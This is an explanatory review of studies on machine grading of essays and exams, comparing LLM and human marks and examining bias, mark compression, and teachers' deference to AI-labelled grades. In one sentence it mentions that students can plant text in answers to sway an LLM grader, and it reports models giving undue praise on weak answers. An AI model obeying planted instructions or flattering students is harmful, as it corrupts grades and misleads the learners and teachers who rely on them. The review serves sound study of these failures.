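Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams onto computers, starting with the basic school exam in 2027. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could help mark the essays in these exams. The researchers used 781 essays by 9th-grade pupils and 764 by 12th-grade pupils from a national trial in 2024, each already marked by two people. The rubric has nine categories, such as argumentation and punctuation, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. The researchers submitted each essay nine times, once for each category. They tried five models on the younger pupils' essays (OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and two of these on the older pupils' essays.

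In 9th grade, machine marks were fairly close to human marks. GPT-4o's totals were 2.7 points away from the average of the two human marks, and o4-mini's were almost as close and neither lenient nor harsh overall. In 12th grade, GPT-4.1 marked 4.7 points too high, and a prompt with stronger instructions against leniency reduced this only to 4.3.

The averages suggest that the models went wrong by not raising their standard for older pupils, although both had the rubric for the right grade. Human markers gave the 9th grade 16.1 points on average and the 12th grade 13.9, since the standard expected of older pupils is higher. GPT-4.1's averages work out at about 17.8 and 18.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave the older pupils slightly more.

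Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models are comparable to human markers. Their data support this for some categories, such as vocabulary, but their two measures need careful interpretation. One is the share of machine totals that fall within the "human range", which was 46% to 68% in 9th grade and 36% to 55% in 12th. The bottom of the human range is the sum of the lower human marks in each category, and the top is the sum of the higher ones. If one marker is more generous about content and the other about spelling, the range can be several points wide even when their totals are identical, which overstates how closely the machine matches them.

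The other yardstick errs the opposite way, by being too strict. It compares the machine's distance from the average of the two human marks with each human's own distance from that average. Each human's mark is part of the average and pulls it closer to that mark. If markers' errors are independent, a third human would typically be about 1.7 times as far from the average as each of the first two, so a machine can miss this standard and still be as good as a person.

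AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, reports much closer agreement using Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Corsi and colleagues tested. The model ran inside Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets it open files and carry out a long task without step-by-step instructions. It marked scanned answers to a 20-mark computer graphics midterm at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Students had written the answers by hand in a mixture of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 of the papers before seeing any machine marks. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.97 and differed by 0.85 marks on average. The machine's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average.

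Agreement was much lower on single questions than on totals, where errors partly cancel if a model is too generous on one question and too harsh on another. A quarter of the marks were for multiple-choice questions, on which the machine matched AlGhamdi on 99 of 100 answers. On the written questions, exact agreement was around 60%. Weighted kappa was only 0.26 and 0.15 on two items about screen refresh rates, because the model tended to give credit for correct definitions even when the student hadn't used them to respond to the misleading advice in the question.

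Before calculating the published figures, AlGhamdi also reviewed disagreements of half a mark or more between the human and machine marks, and revised the marks that seemed plainly wrong. This changed eight human marks to match the machine's and overrode seven machine marks. The revisions make the agreement look better than it was, though they are a sensible way to settle students' grades. In a separate sample of 15 papers, where AlGhamdi left the marks alone, the correlation was still 0.95, but the machine was 1.18 marks too high.

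Mathematics exams have given mixed results. According to AlGhamdi's review of earlier work, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica had GPT-5 mark 342 students' open-ended answers on a calculus exam at ETH Zürich. GPT-5's marks accounted for 85% of the variation in the teaching assistants' marks (a correlation of about 0.92) and were somewhat higher on average (7.89 against 7.35).

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found a much poorer match with newer models. They used about 28 scripts from a discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions, some requiring proofs. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 in two settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation with the human totals, at 0.58.

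The researchers' first prompt asked for strict use of the rubric, and the models took off too many marks. A more lenient prompt, which gave credit for partly correct reasoning, reduced every model's average error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 12.7 points to 8.0. But its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so it was worse at separating stronger scripts from weaker ones. The researchers wrote the lenient prompt after seeing results on this exam, so it might reduce error less on another one. The correlations are also rough because they come from only 28 scripts.

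In August 2026 several outlets reported a study by Cardiff University and the University of Melbourne. Two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays, according to IT之家's *卡迪夫大学新研究：AI尚无法像人类教师一样可靠地批改作业* (2026). Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports the main finding, that ChatGPT tended to give higher marks than humans did, and adds that its marks were not a reliable guide to students' performance. The detailed figures come from DoNews' *研究显示AI批改学生论文可靠性不足* (2026), a brief item labelled as written by AI software, so I'd treat these figures as provisional. It reports that the study used seven criteria and four kinds of prompt, and that ChatGPT's average marks differed from the human average by up to 16.1 marks, and its marks for single essays by up to 40. It also says that ChatGPT's marks tended towards the middle of the range. It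 doesn't identify the versions of ChatGPT.

The strongest evidence for machine marking comes from *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), which split marking into small judgements. The study used 631 German answers from economics and medical education, scored by two to five people on 103 separate criteria. It tested 523 prompt configurations across 15 open-weight models, which a university can run on its own computers. Replacing one human marker with the best-performing combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement within the group on 91 of the 103 criteria. A department that has to choose one combination in advance would probably get somewhat weaker results.

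### Why the results differ so much

| Source | Models | Work marked | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 608 psychology assignments | Best QWK 0.35 to 0.62, depending on university |
| Karjus and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,545 school essays | Smallest average error 2.7 points out of 27 in 9th grade, 3.4 in 12th |
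| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 20 handwritten exams | Correlation 0.97 |
| Sapkota and Murshed | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 28 mathematics exams | Best correlation 0.58 |
| Baumartz and colleagues | 15 open-weight models | 631 answers in economics and medicine | As good as a human marker's on 91 of 103 criteria |
| Cardiff study, as DoNews reports it | Two versions of ChatGPT | 50 bioscience essays | Averages up to 16.1 marks apart |

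The spread extends beyond these six. AlGhamdi cites Emirtekin's review of 49 studies up to mid-2025, in which QWK ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

The choice of model explains less of the variation in agreement than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a correlation of 0.97 with the human totals on the computer graphics exam and a rank correlation of 0.43 on psychology assignments from Manchester Metropolitan. The newest models in the table matched human marks less closely on the mathematics exam than GPT-5 did on calculus. The exams differ, so this comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that agreement rises with each release. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well compress marks less, but this needs to be checked.

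The type of task matters more. The computer graphics exam had short questions worth a few marks each at most, and the marker checked whether certain points were there. A psychology essay gets one overall mark. Even within AlGhamdi's exam, weighted kappa fell from 0.98 on multiple choice to 0.65 on the question that asked students to judge between competing explanations.

**The rubric** seems to help when it is specific to the question. AlGhamdi's scheme listed the points that earned credit on each item. In another study in AlGhamdi's review, ChatGPT-4 marked medical short answers too generously, but giving it a question-specific rubric removed the difference from human markers. The rubrics that helped so little in Corsi and colleagues' study were general descriptions of First or upper-second work. I think the full rubric most likely didn't help because the model had only the wording to go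 on, while a tutor can interpret a phrase like "excellent command of material" from years of marking essays. The study didn't test this explanation.

Marked examples would supply some of that missing background, and the evidence for them is moderately encouraging. Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), whose *S-GRADES* benchmark combines 14 collections of marked answers, describe earlier work on science short answers in which adding examples raised QWK by 0.08 compared with adding intermediate reasoning steps. They also describe a study of English-language essays in which one model did better without examples. Corsi and colleagues left examples out partly because it is hard to choose them well. Research on other tasks has found that reordering the same examples can take a model's performance from near its best to near chance.

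Karjus and colleagues trained simple statistical models on local human marks for the five language categories of the Estonian rubric, using features such as corrections from a spelling and grammar tool. These models did as well as the LLMs or better, most clearly on spelling and punctuation, though they had a small advantage because they could predict fractions of a mark and the LLMs could not.

**The range of marks** affects correlation even when the marking is equally good. Suppose a marker's random errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks out of 100. If students' true marks had a standard deviation of 14, about the spread in AlGhamdi's sample, the marker's marks would correlate with them at 0.94. With a standard deviation of 7, as at Nottingham, the correlation would be 0.81. But range can't fully explain the differences in agreement, because Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread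 of the three universities and the weakest agreement.

The average human mark also helps to explain why some studies find machines too generous and others find them too harsh. A model that pulls marks towards 60 will undermark a strong class and overmark a weak one. At Cambridge, human marks averaged 68, and all three models marked too low. The prompt also affects the marks a model gives, as the mathematics exam showed, so a department can't reuse another study's correction, such as "take off three marks".

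### How a high correlation can hide wrong grades

In AlGhamdi's exam, the pass mark was 10 out of 20, a B needed 14 and an A needed 17. If the machine had given every paper exactly 0.68 marks more than the human did, the correlation would still be 1, but every student whom the human placed less than 0.68 below a boundary would move up a grade. Across the three boundaries, this would affect students in about 2 marks of the scale. The human marks ran from 6.75 to 17, so if they were evenly spread, about a fifth of the students would get a higher grade.

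AlGhamdi calculates that about 95% of the machine totals fall between 0.7 marks below the human total and 2.0 marks above it. The software flagged any paper within two marks of a boundary for human review. It flagged 46 of the 60 papers, largely because of that rule, since most students are near a boundary on an exam this short.

Correlation also fails to detect compression. If a program kept the students in exactly the right order but shrank every mark's distance from 61 to three-tenths of what it should be, the correlation would still be 1. That amount of shrinkage is close to what Claude did to the psychology assignments on average. An essay worth 75, a First, would get 65, and an essay worth 45, a Third, would get 56, a lower second. Only an essay worth more than 90 would get a First.

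In practice, errors of level, compression and random error occur together. GPT's rank correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge was the highest of any single model, but GPT still put about four in ten of the essays there in a different degree class from the human mark.

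## Which answers and students do machines misjudge?

A machine's mark can match the tutor's without measuring the intended quality, such as skill in arguing or an understanding of heat. Construct validity is the extent to which a mark reflects that quality.

Suppose a student writes 190 words on the question about charging drivers, arguing that the charge would cut traffic and weighing this against the cost to poorer drivers. The tutor gives the answer 2 for weighing an objection. A program also gives it 2, but only because it is long and contains the word "however". Students who weigh objections usually write more and use such words, so the tutor and the program will agree on most of the class. But the program gives 1 to a student who makes the same case in 60 plain words, and 2 to a student who stretches a single reason to 190 words and includes a "however". If few students write in either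 of these ways, QWK stays high even though those few get the wrong mark.

### Length, rare words and nonsense

Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became a prominent critic of software that takes such shortcuts. In 2005 Perelman found that scores on sample essays for the SAT, an American college entrance test, closely followed the essays' length, and that factual errors didn't lower them. Human readers had scored those essays, so machines weren't the first to reward length and overlook errors. In 2012 Perelman showed that long, pretentious essays could get higher scores from e-rater than well-written ones.

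Two years later, Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. A user types three keywords, and the program combines them with obscure words to produce correctly spelled but meaningless essays. According to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), e-rater consistently gave these essays 5 or 6 out of 6.

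Neural networks trained on human marks had different faults. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), two of them gave the same BABEL essay 22 and 18 out of 30. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) traced how much each word added to a mark. Rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered the mark and common ones such as "celebration" raised it, the reverse of what Perelman's work would suggest. A false statement such as "the world is flat" could also raise the mark if it came at the start of the essay.

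A current LLM would probably recognise BABEL's output as nonsense, though none of these studies tested one. For LLMs, the evidence on length is mixed. Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, gave GPT-4 and three student assistants the same sets of five short macroeconomics answers. When GPT-4 ranked the answers from best to worst, it did not consistently favour longer ones more than the assistants did. When it gave each answer points, it favoured long answers more than they did.

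The researchers also added an answer written by an earlier GPT model to 39 of the 60 sets, to see whether GPT-4 would prefer fluent machine prose. GPT-4 favoured these answers no more than the human markers did. These tests date from 2023. When the 2026 models marked the British psychology assignments, sentence complexity and readability predicted the machine marks but not the human ones.

### Sound answers that look wrong

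A tutor usually writes a model answer with one solution in mind. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) describes an exam in which students typed commands and each question built on the one before. Some students chose their own file names in an early question and used them correctly later, but the LLMs took marks off because the names didn't match the model answer. This was partly because the researchers had the LLMs mark each answer separately. A tutor reading the whole exam would have recognised the names.

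Machine grading of unusual arguments in essays is harder to test, since someone must first decide whether each argument is sound. Most of the evidence is indirect. *Enhancing graduate students’ evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* reviews earlier research and concludes that automated scoring handles surface features of language better than meaning, reasoning and originality. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared LLMs with teachers on separate criteria. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, gave average marks statistically indistinguishable from the teachers' only for spelling and punctuation and for expression. This fits the idea that LLMs have more trouble with content, but a model can match the teachers' average while misjudging many individual essays.

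### Wrong answers that look sound

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) examines what LLMs write about weak answers. Teaching staff and three commercial LLMs from 2025 marked 3,041 answers to 50 open-ended computer science questions at a Spanish university. Each model had the question and the instructor's ideal answer, and the LLMs' marks correlated with the staff's at about 0.8.

The comments differed much more. On answers that earned 0 to 2 out of 10, instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments, compared with 5% to 7% for the models. The models mostly listed what was missing, so a student who believed something false would typically learn only that the answer was incomplete. The models also included praise in 47% to 57% of their comments on these answers, compared with 23% for instructors.

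The size of this difference is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues counted misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect", so the count would miss comments that corrected a mistake without using those words. The instructors also wrote about twice as much per comment, which gave them more room to discuss errors.

The study also casts doubt on marks for separate criteria. The models' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. When the reasoning score rises and falls almost exactly with the coverage score, a tutor can't treat it as separate evidence about the student's reasoning.

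LLMs can also give credit for understanding that a student hasn't shown. In a University of Georgia study, Mixtral, an open model released in 2023, marked middle school pupils' written science answers. One task asked what happens to particles when they are heated. The model credited some pupils with knowing that the particles move faster when they had only mentioned that the temperature rose. Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, calls this "over-inferring" because a person could not tell from the writing whether the pupil knew it.

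Mixtral's accuracy was 33.5% when it wrote its own rubrics and just over 50% when it used human rubrics. It relied on shortcuts most when it was given graded examples without explanations of the grades, so tutors who add examples to a prompt should probably explain each grade. Newer models are much more capable, but the study by Zhao and colleagues suggests that models still tended to check for expected content in 2025.

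Handwriting adds another source of error. If software reads "increases" as "decreases", the LLM may correctly grade an answer the student didn't write. A reviewer who sees only the typed transcript can't notice the mistake. Misreading need not be common, though. In AlGhamdi's computer graphics exam, students wrote by hand in Arabic and English, and the machine's totals were still close to the tutor's.

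Some wrong marks result from students gaming the grader. A student can plant text in an answer to sway an LLM's mark, and *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) calls this a realistic prospect in classrooms.

### Gaps between groups of students

A fairness check of machine grading has to measure how much the gap between machine and human marks differs between groups of students. Suppose human markers give one group an average of 4.0 and another 3.5, while a program gives them 3.6 and 3.1. The program marks both groups 0.4 lower than the humans do, so it adds nothing to the 0.5 difference between the groups. If it gave the second group 2.9 instead, it would widen that difference by 0.2.

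In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of Educational Testing Service (ETS) had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12, on a scale of 1 to 6. The Hechinger Report describes their unpublished draft from that June. Neither the model nor the human markers had information on the pupils' race.

| | Human average | GPT-4o average | GPT-4o harsher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
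| Asian American pupils | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

White, Black and Hispanic pupils each lost about 0.9, so Asian American pupils lost roughly an extra quarter of a mark. The researchers could not explain the difference. It may be due to mark compression, because Asian American pupils had the highest human marks and GPT-4o gave only three 6s where the humans gave 732. Asian American pupils were 0.6 above the overall average in the human marks and 0.4 above it in GPT-4o's, the same result as if a program had shrunk every difference between essays by a third, whoever wrote them.

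To tell whether compression or a reaction to something else in the writing lowers Asian American pupils' marks, researchers would have to compare their essays with other pupils' essays that human graders had marked the same. The Hechinger Report doesn't include this comparison. Asian American pupils would lose marks either way, but the remedies would differ.

Older systems erred in the opposite direction. A 2012 study found that e-rater gave inflated marks to students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), perhaps because some had memorised well-structured but off-topic paragraphs. A 2021 system built on BERT also marked Asian Americans higher than human graders did.

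*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o again on about 5,200 essays from another American collection. The prompt included an example essay for each mark and the share of essays that received that mark. This time the difference between machine and human averages was small or negligible for every group, and for Asian and Pacific Islander students it was not statistically significant. Both the prompt and the essays had changed, so it isn't clear which made the extra penalty disappear.

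GPT-4o's marks still differed between groups. Burleigh and colleagues report these gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average marks divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The gap was 0.34 between English learners and other pupils, and 0.38 between pupils from poorer and better-off homes. The largest gap, 0.71, was between Black and Asian or Pacific Islander pupils. The human marks showed similar patterns, so these figures do not show that GPT-4o added bias.

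Some published figures on machine bias are ambiguous. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) reports a bias of −0.59 standard deviations for English learners from a neural network trained on human marks. The paper's formula subtracts human marks from machine marks, so this should mean that the network marks English learners lower than humans do. But the network's QWK of 0.86 implies a typical error of only about 0.53 standard deviations across all essays, so an average error of 0.59 for a whole group would be surprising. The figure looks more like an ordinary gap in marks between English learners and other students.

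### First language and style

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent study of first-language bias. Gayed used a version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 marked essays, to score 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay's human score, so Gayed compared the model's scores for essays in the same band.

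In every band, the model scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Compared with the average for their band, German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations higher, and Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 lower. When humans had placed an essay in the low band, the model moved it up to medium 51% of the time if the writer spoke a European language, but only 34% of the time if the writer spoke an East Asian language.

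Gayed offers two explanations. The model may react to habits of phrasing or organisation that the rubric doesn't cover, or the bands may be too broad, so that German speakers' "high" essays really are better than Japanese speakers'. Gayed's tables support the second explanation more than the paper suggests. Humans put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of Japanese speakers', and a group with more high essays probably has better essays within each band too. Across the 11 languages, the share of essays in the high band correlates at 0.94 with how generously the model scored the group. This doesn't rule out bias, but the study is weaker evidence of it than the raw differences suggest.

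Researchers can avoid this problem by changing an answer's style but not its content. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers in standard English to 20 essay, 20 mathematics and 20 programming questions. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore style.

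| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama | Marks lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, most of the changes made no reliable difference. Llama penalized informal essays very consistently. Its effect size of 4.25 implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 marks, so nearly all of the 20 essays must have lost about two marks. The study's weakness is that nobody marked the rewritten essays by hand. Rewriting an argument in slang can make it less precise, so some of the lost marks may have been deserved.

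Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, ran a similar matched-pair test on three open models and found a smaller effect. The most affected model wrongly rejected correct answers 5 percentage points more often when the answers were in non-standard English. In their simulations, even an error of this size could build up in a tutoring program that chooses each student's next task based on the last result, because the program keeps giving capable students easier work.

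Newer commercial models have shown a related problem with speech. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who had read the same script. Differences in content can't explain the gap, which matters for oral exams.

Whether a penalty for non-standard English is unfair depends on what the mark is meant to measure. TOEFL is partly a test of grammar, so the penalty can be fair there, but in a biology exam that gives no marks for English, the same deduction would be an error of construct validity.

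### Feedback that changes with the student's race or gender

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade pupils. They submitted each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the pupil's race, gender, achievement, motivation or learning needs. When a pupil was described as an English learner, the models focused on spelling and grammar and commented less on argument and evidence. They gave pupils described as Black more praise and less criticism. They were more likely to give girls remarks such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while they asked boys for more evidence.

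To measure the change, the researchers picked the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each description. For English learners, these words made up 4.9% of the comments when the prompt gave no description and 8.7% when it did. For Black pupils the share rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, and for girls from 6.1% to 6.7%. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the change, because the researchers chose words that were more common under each description, and they don't measure how much worse the advice was. Names associated with a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than an explicit description.

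According to Sparks (2026) in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, the study tested older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) and did not include newer ones such as ChatGPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Sparks also describes a fifth-grade teacher, Katrina Sacurom, who as a simple precaution avoids giving her AI writing coach background on particular students. She prompts it with her rubric and the skills she wants them to practise.

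How a student is described can affect marks as well as comments. Burleigh and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to students described as Black or White than to students described as Hispanic or whose race was not mentioned.

### Whether the human marks were fair

Comparing a machine with human markers can't reveal a bias that both share, such as harsher marking of English learners. Tan and colleagues review research showing that teachers, too, overpraise minority students and hold back criticism from them, and that they expect less of English learners and pupils with learning disabilities.

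The people who marked the essays used by Burleigh and colleagues were trained to avoid bias, but average marks still differed between groups. The researchers point out that unequal schooling could produce real differences in the writing. In the ETS analysis, markers who didn't know a pupil's race could still react to features of the writing. Neither study shows how much of the gap in human marks was deserved. Researchers could find out more by giving human markers the same matched pairs given to machines. Jadhav and colleagues can show that two models marked informal essays down, but without that comparison they can't show that a tutor would have been fairer.

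### Which errors a reviewer could see

A reviewer who reads one script carefully could catch several of these errors, if the right material is at hand.

| Error | What a reviewer needs to see it |
|---|---|
| Credit for a false statement | Knowledge of the subject |
| Credit for understanding the student didn't show | The student's exact words beside the rubric |
| Marks lost for a sound but unexpected solution | The whole script, including earlier answers |
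| Misread handwriting | The original page |
| Marks gained for length or lost for style | Two versions of the same answer, or statistics over many scripts |
| Harsher marking of one group | Many scripts, with independent human marks and each student's group |
| Mark compression | Many scripts with independent human marks |

Some visible errors are harder to spot than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined LLM feedback on statistics exams. In one comment, the model brought birds and fish into a question about owning dogs or cats, which any reader would notice. In eight others, its explanation of ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, confused them with variables whose categories have none. A tired reviewer could easily accept that explanation because it was well written.

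Tutors can't detect the errors at the bottom of the table by checking scripts one at a time, even if they check every script, because each mark is within the range that competent markers would defend. For example, if a model gives a Korean student's essay 3.0 but would have given a German student's equally good essay 3.5, a tutor reading the Korean student's essay may well find 3.0 reasonable.

Detecting a small difference between groups takes more scripts than most courses have. If the gap between machine and human marks has a standard deviation of 0.8 marks across essays, a department would need about 160 independently marked essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra quarter-mark penalty, like the one in the ETS analysis. A large style penalty is much easier to find. A tutor could rewrite a few answers in plainer or less standard English, submit both versions, and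 compare the marks.

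## Do reviewers correct a wrong machine mark?

Suppose a program gives an essay 52 out of 100, and a tutor who would have given it 60 settles on 56. Whether it was a mistake to move towards the program's mark depends on why the tutor moved.

The tutor may have anchored, meaning their judgement shifted towards a number they had already seen. The source of the number doesn't matter, so a 52 from a colleague would have had the same effect. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, despite evidence against it. For example, a tutor might read an essay that plainly weighs an objection and still accept the program's claim that it doesn't, because they think software is consistent.

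The tutor may also be right to move. If the program is as accurate as the tutor and their errors are independent, the best estimate lies halfway between the two marks, at 56. Researchers measure the size of such a move as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final mark − first mark) ÷ (suggested mark − first mark)

The weight a tutor gives the program's mark is the change in the tutor's mark divided by the gap between the program's mark and the tutor's first mark. A weight of 0 means ignoring the program, and 1 means adopting its mark. If a tutor first gives 60, sees the program's 52 and settles on 56, the weight is (56 − 60) ÷ (52 − 60) = 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average. The right weight depends on accuracy. If the tutor's random errors have a standard deviation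 of 5 marks and the program's have one of 10, the weight should be only 25 ÷ (25 + 100) = 0.2, which gives a final mark of 58.4 instead of 56.

Each explanation requires a different experiment. To measure how much a number influences people, researchers have to compare those who saw it with those who didn't. To isolate the effect of believing a machine produced it, they have to show the same number under a human label and a machine label. To tell whether reliance is justified, they need to know how often the tool is right and whether people follow it more when it is. None of the grading experiments described here does all three.

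### The same wrong mark under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, varied the label. They recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece, mainly through school e-mail lists, regional boards and professional forums. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject area, with a list showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. The exercise came with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. It was too harsh for teachers who saw an answer with four correct parts, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for those who saw an answer with one correct part, where the fair mark was 2.

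The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The main outcome was the absolute difference between that mark and the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a difference of 3.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | Teachers |
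|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 when 8 was fair | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | 677 |
| Lenient: 5 when 2 was fair | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) | 662 |

When the mark was harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought a machine had given it. The average gap was larger by 0.200, or 14%. The difference rose to 0.300 in a regression that allowed for the teachers' subjects, counties, ages, experience and usual leniency, and dividing this by 1.384 gives the paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap. Such adjustments are normal, and chance could easily account for the change from 0.2 to 0.3, but the change means 22% is not a precise figure. If every teacher had either left the 5 alone or corrected it completely, a difference of 0.3 would mean that ten more teachers in every hundred left it alone.

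For lenient marks there was no detectable difference between the labels, but this estimate is much less certain than the one for harsh marks, and its interval includes an effect as large. A combined analysis in the paper's appendix finds that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. However, the two estimates in the table differ by 0.41, and if the two groups are independent, their intervals imply a standard error of about 0.28 for that difference, so it would not be significant. The evidence that reviewers correct harsh marks less when they are labeled as AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that this happens only with harsh marks.

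The gaps were also larger for lenient marks than for harsh ones, under both labels. Goulas and colleagues write that scepticism about a lenient AI led teachers to return to the fair grade, but those teachers were still 1.8 marks away from it on average. They corrected lenient marks from the AI about as poorly as those from a colleague, perhaps because they disliked giving anyone 2 out of 10.

### What the Greek experiment leaves open

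Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't measure anchoring. The average gaps of 1.4 to 1.9 could reflect a strong pull towards the 5, but some teachers might have missed the "fair" mark without any suggestion. They might think the one wrong part mattered more than the others, or give a weak answer some credit for effort. Each teacher first marked a different exercise with no suggestion, but that shows only how generous the teacher tends to be.

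Goulas and colleagues say that teachers anchored strongly, and they point to clusters of teachers at "the benchmark grade". Elsewhere in the paper, "benchmark" means the fair mark. If it means the same here, those clusters are teachers who fully corrected the error.

The list made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment mostly tests whether teachers will overrule a mark when they can see the evidence against it. It is weaker evidence of whether they would find the error unaided. The researchers argue that experts who let visible errors through would be even less likely to catch subtle ones, which is plausible but untested.

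Some teachers may also have skimmed. The median time for the whole survey was 7.2 minutes, the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student would receive the mark. Skimming could inflate all four averages, but it can't easily explain the difference between labels, because random assignment spreads those teachers across the groups.

Each teacher also reviewed only one mark. A tutor who checks two hundred scripts might discover that the program is unreliable, or might stop checking after finding the first hundred marks correct. Either could change the result considerably.

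### Which teachers deferred, and why

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was 0.463 among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.486 among those who rated their technological skills highly, and 0.533 among humanities teachers. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and those who teach science and mathematics.

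*AI blind spot*, an August 2026 Monash Business School article about the study, presents younger, better-qualified and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The statistical evidence for these differences is less decisive, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly. The paper warns that some of the intervals overlap, including those for age.

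*Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the public registration filed before the study began, doesn't mention these subgroups either. It plans for 600 teachers in two groups and doesn't mention the harsh and lenient versions. Testing two versions gives two chances of a false positive, but the p-value for harsh marks was 0.003, low enough to remain significant after correcting for that. The subgroup results don't have this protection, so a department shouldn't use them to choose reviewers by age or degree.

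To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked teachers to enter their own mark and then rate the marker on ability, fairness, intent, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on the gap passed through each rating. This method multiplies the label's effect on the rating by the rating's association with the gap. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 difference, or 73%, and perceived responsibility accounted for 0.143, or 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap.

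Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers took a machine's harshness as a sign of competence. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's, whether the marking was harsh or lenient. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the product of the two mediation effects can be positive only if teachers who rated the marker higher ended up closer to the fair mark, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Teachers also rated the marker after deciding on the mark, so those who had let the 5 stand could have rated the marker kindly to justify their decision.

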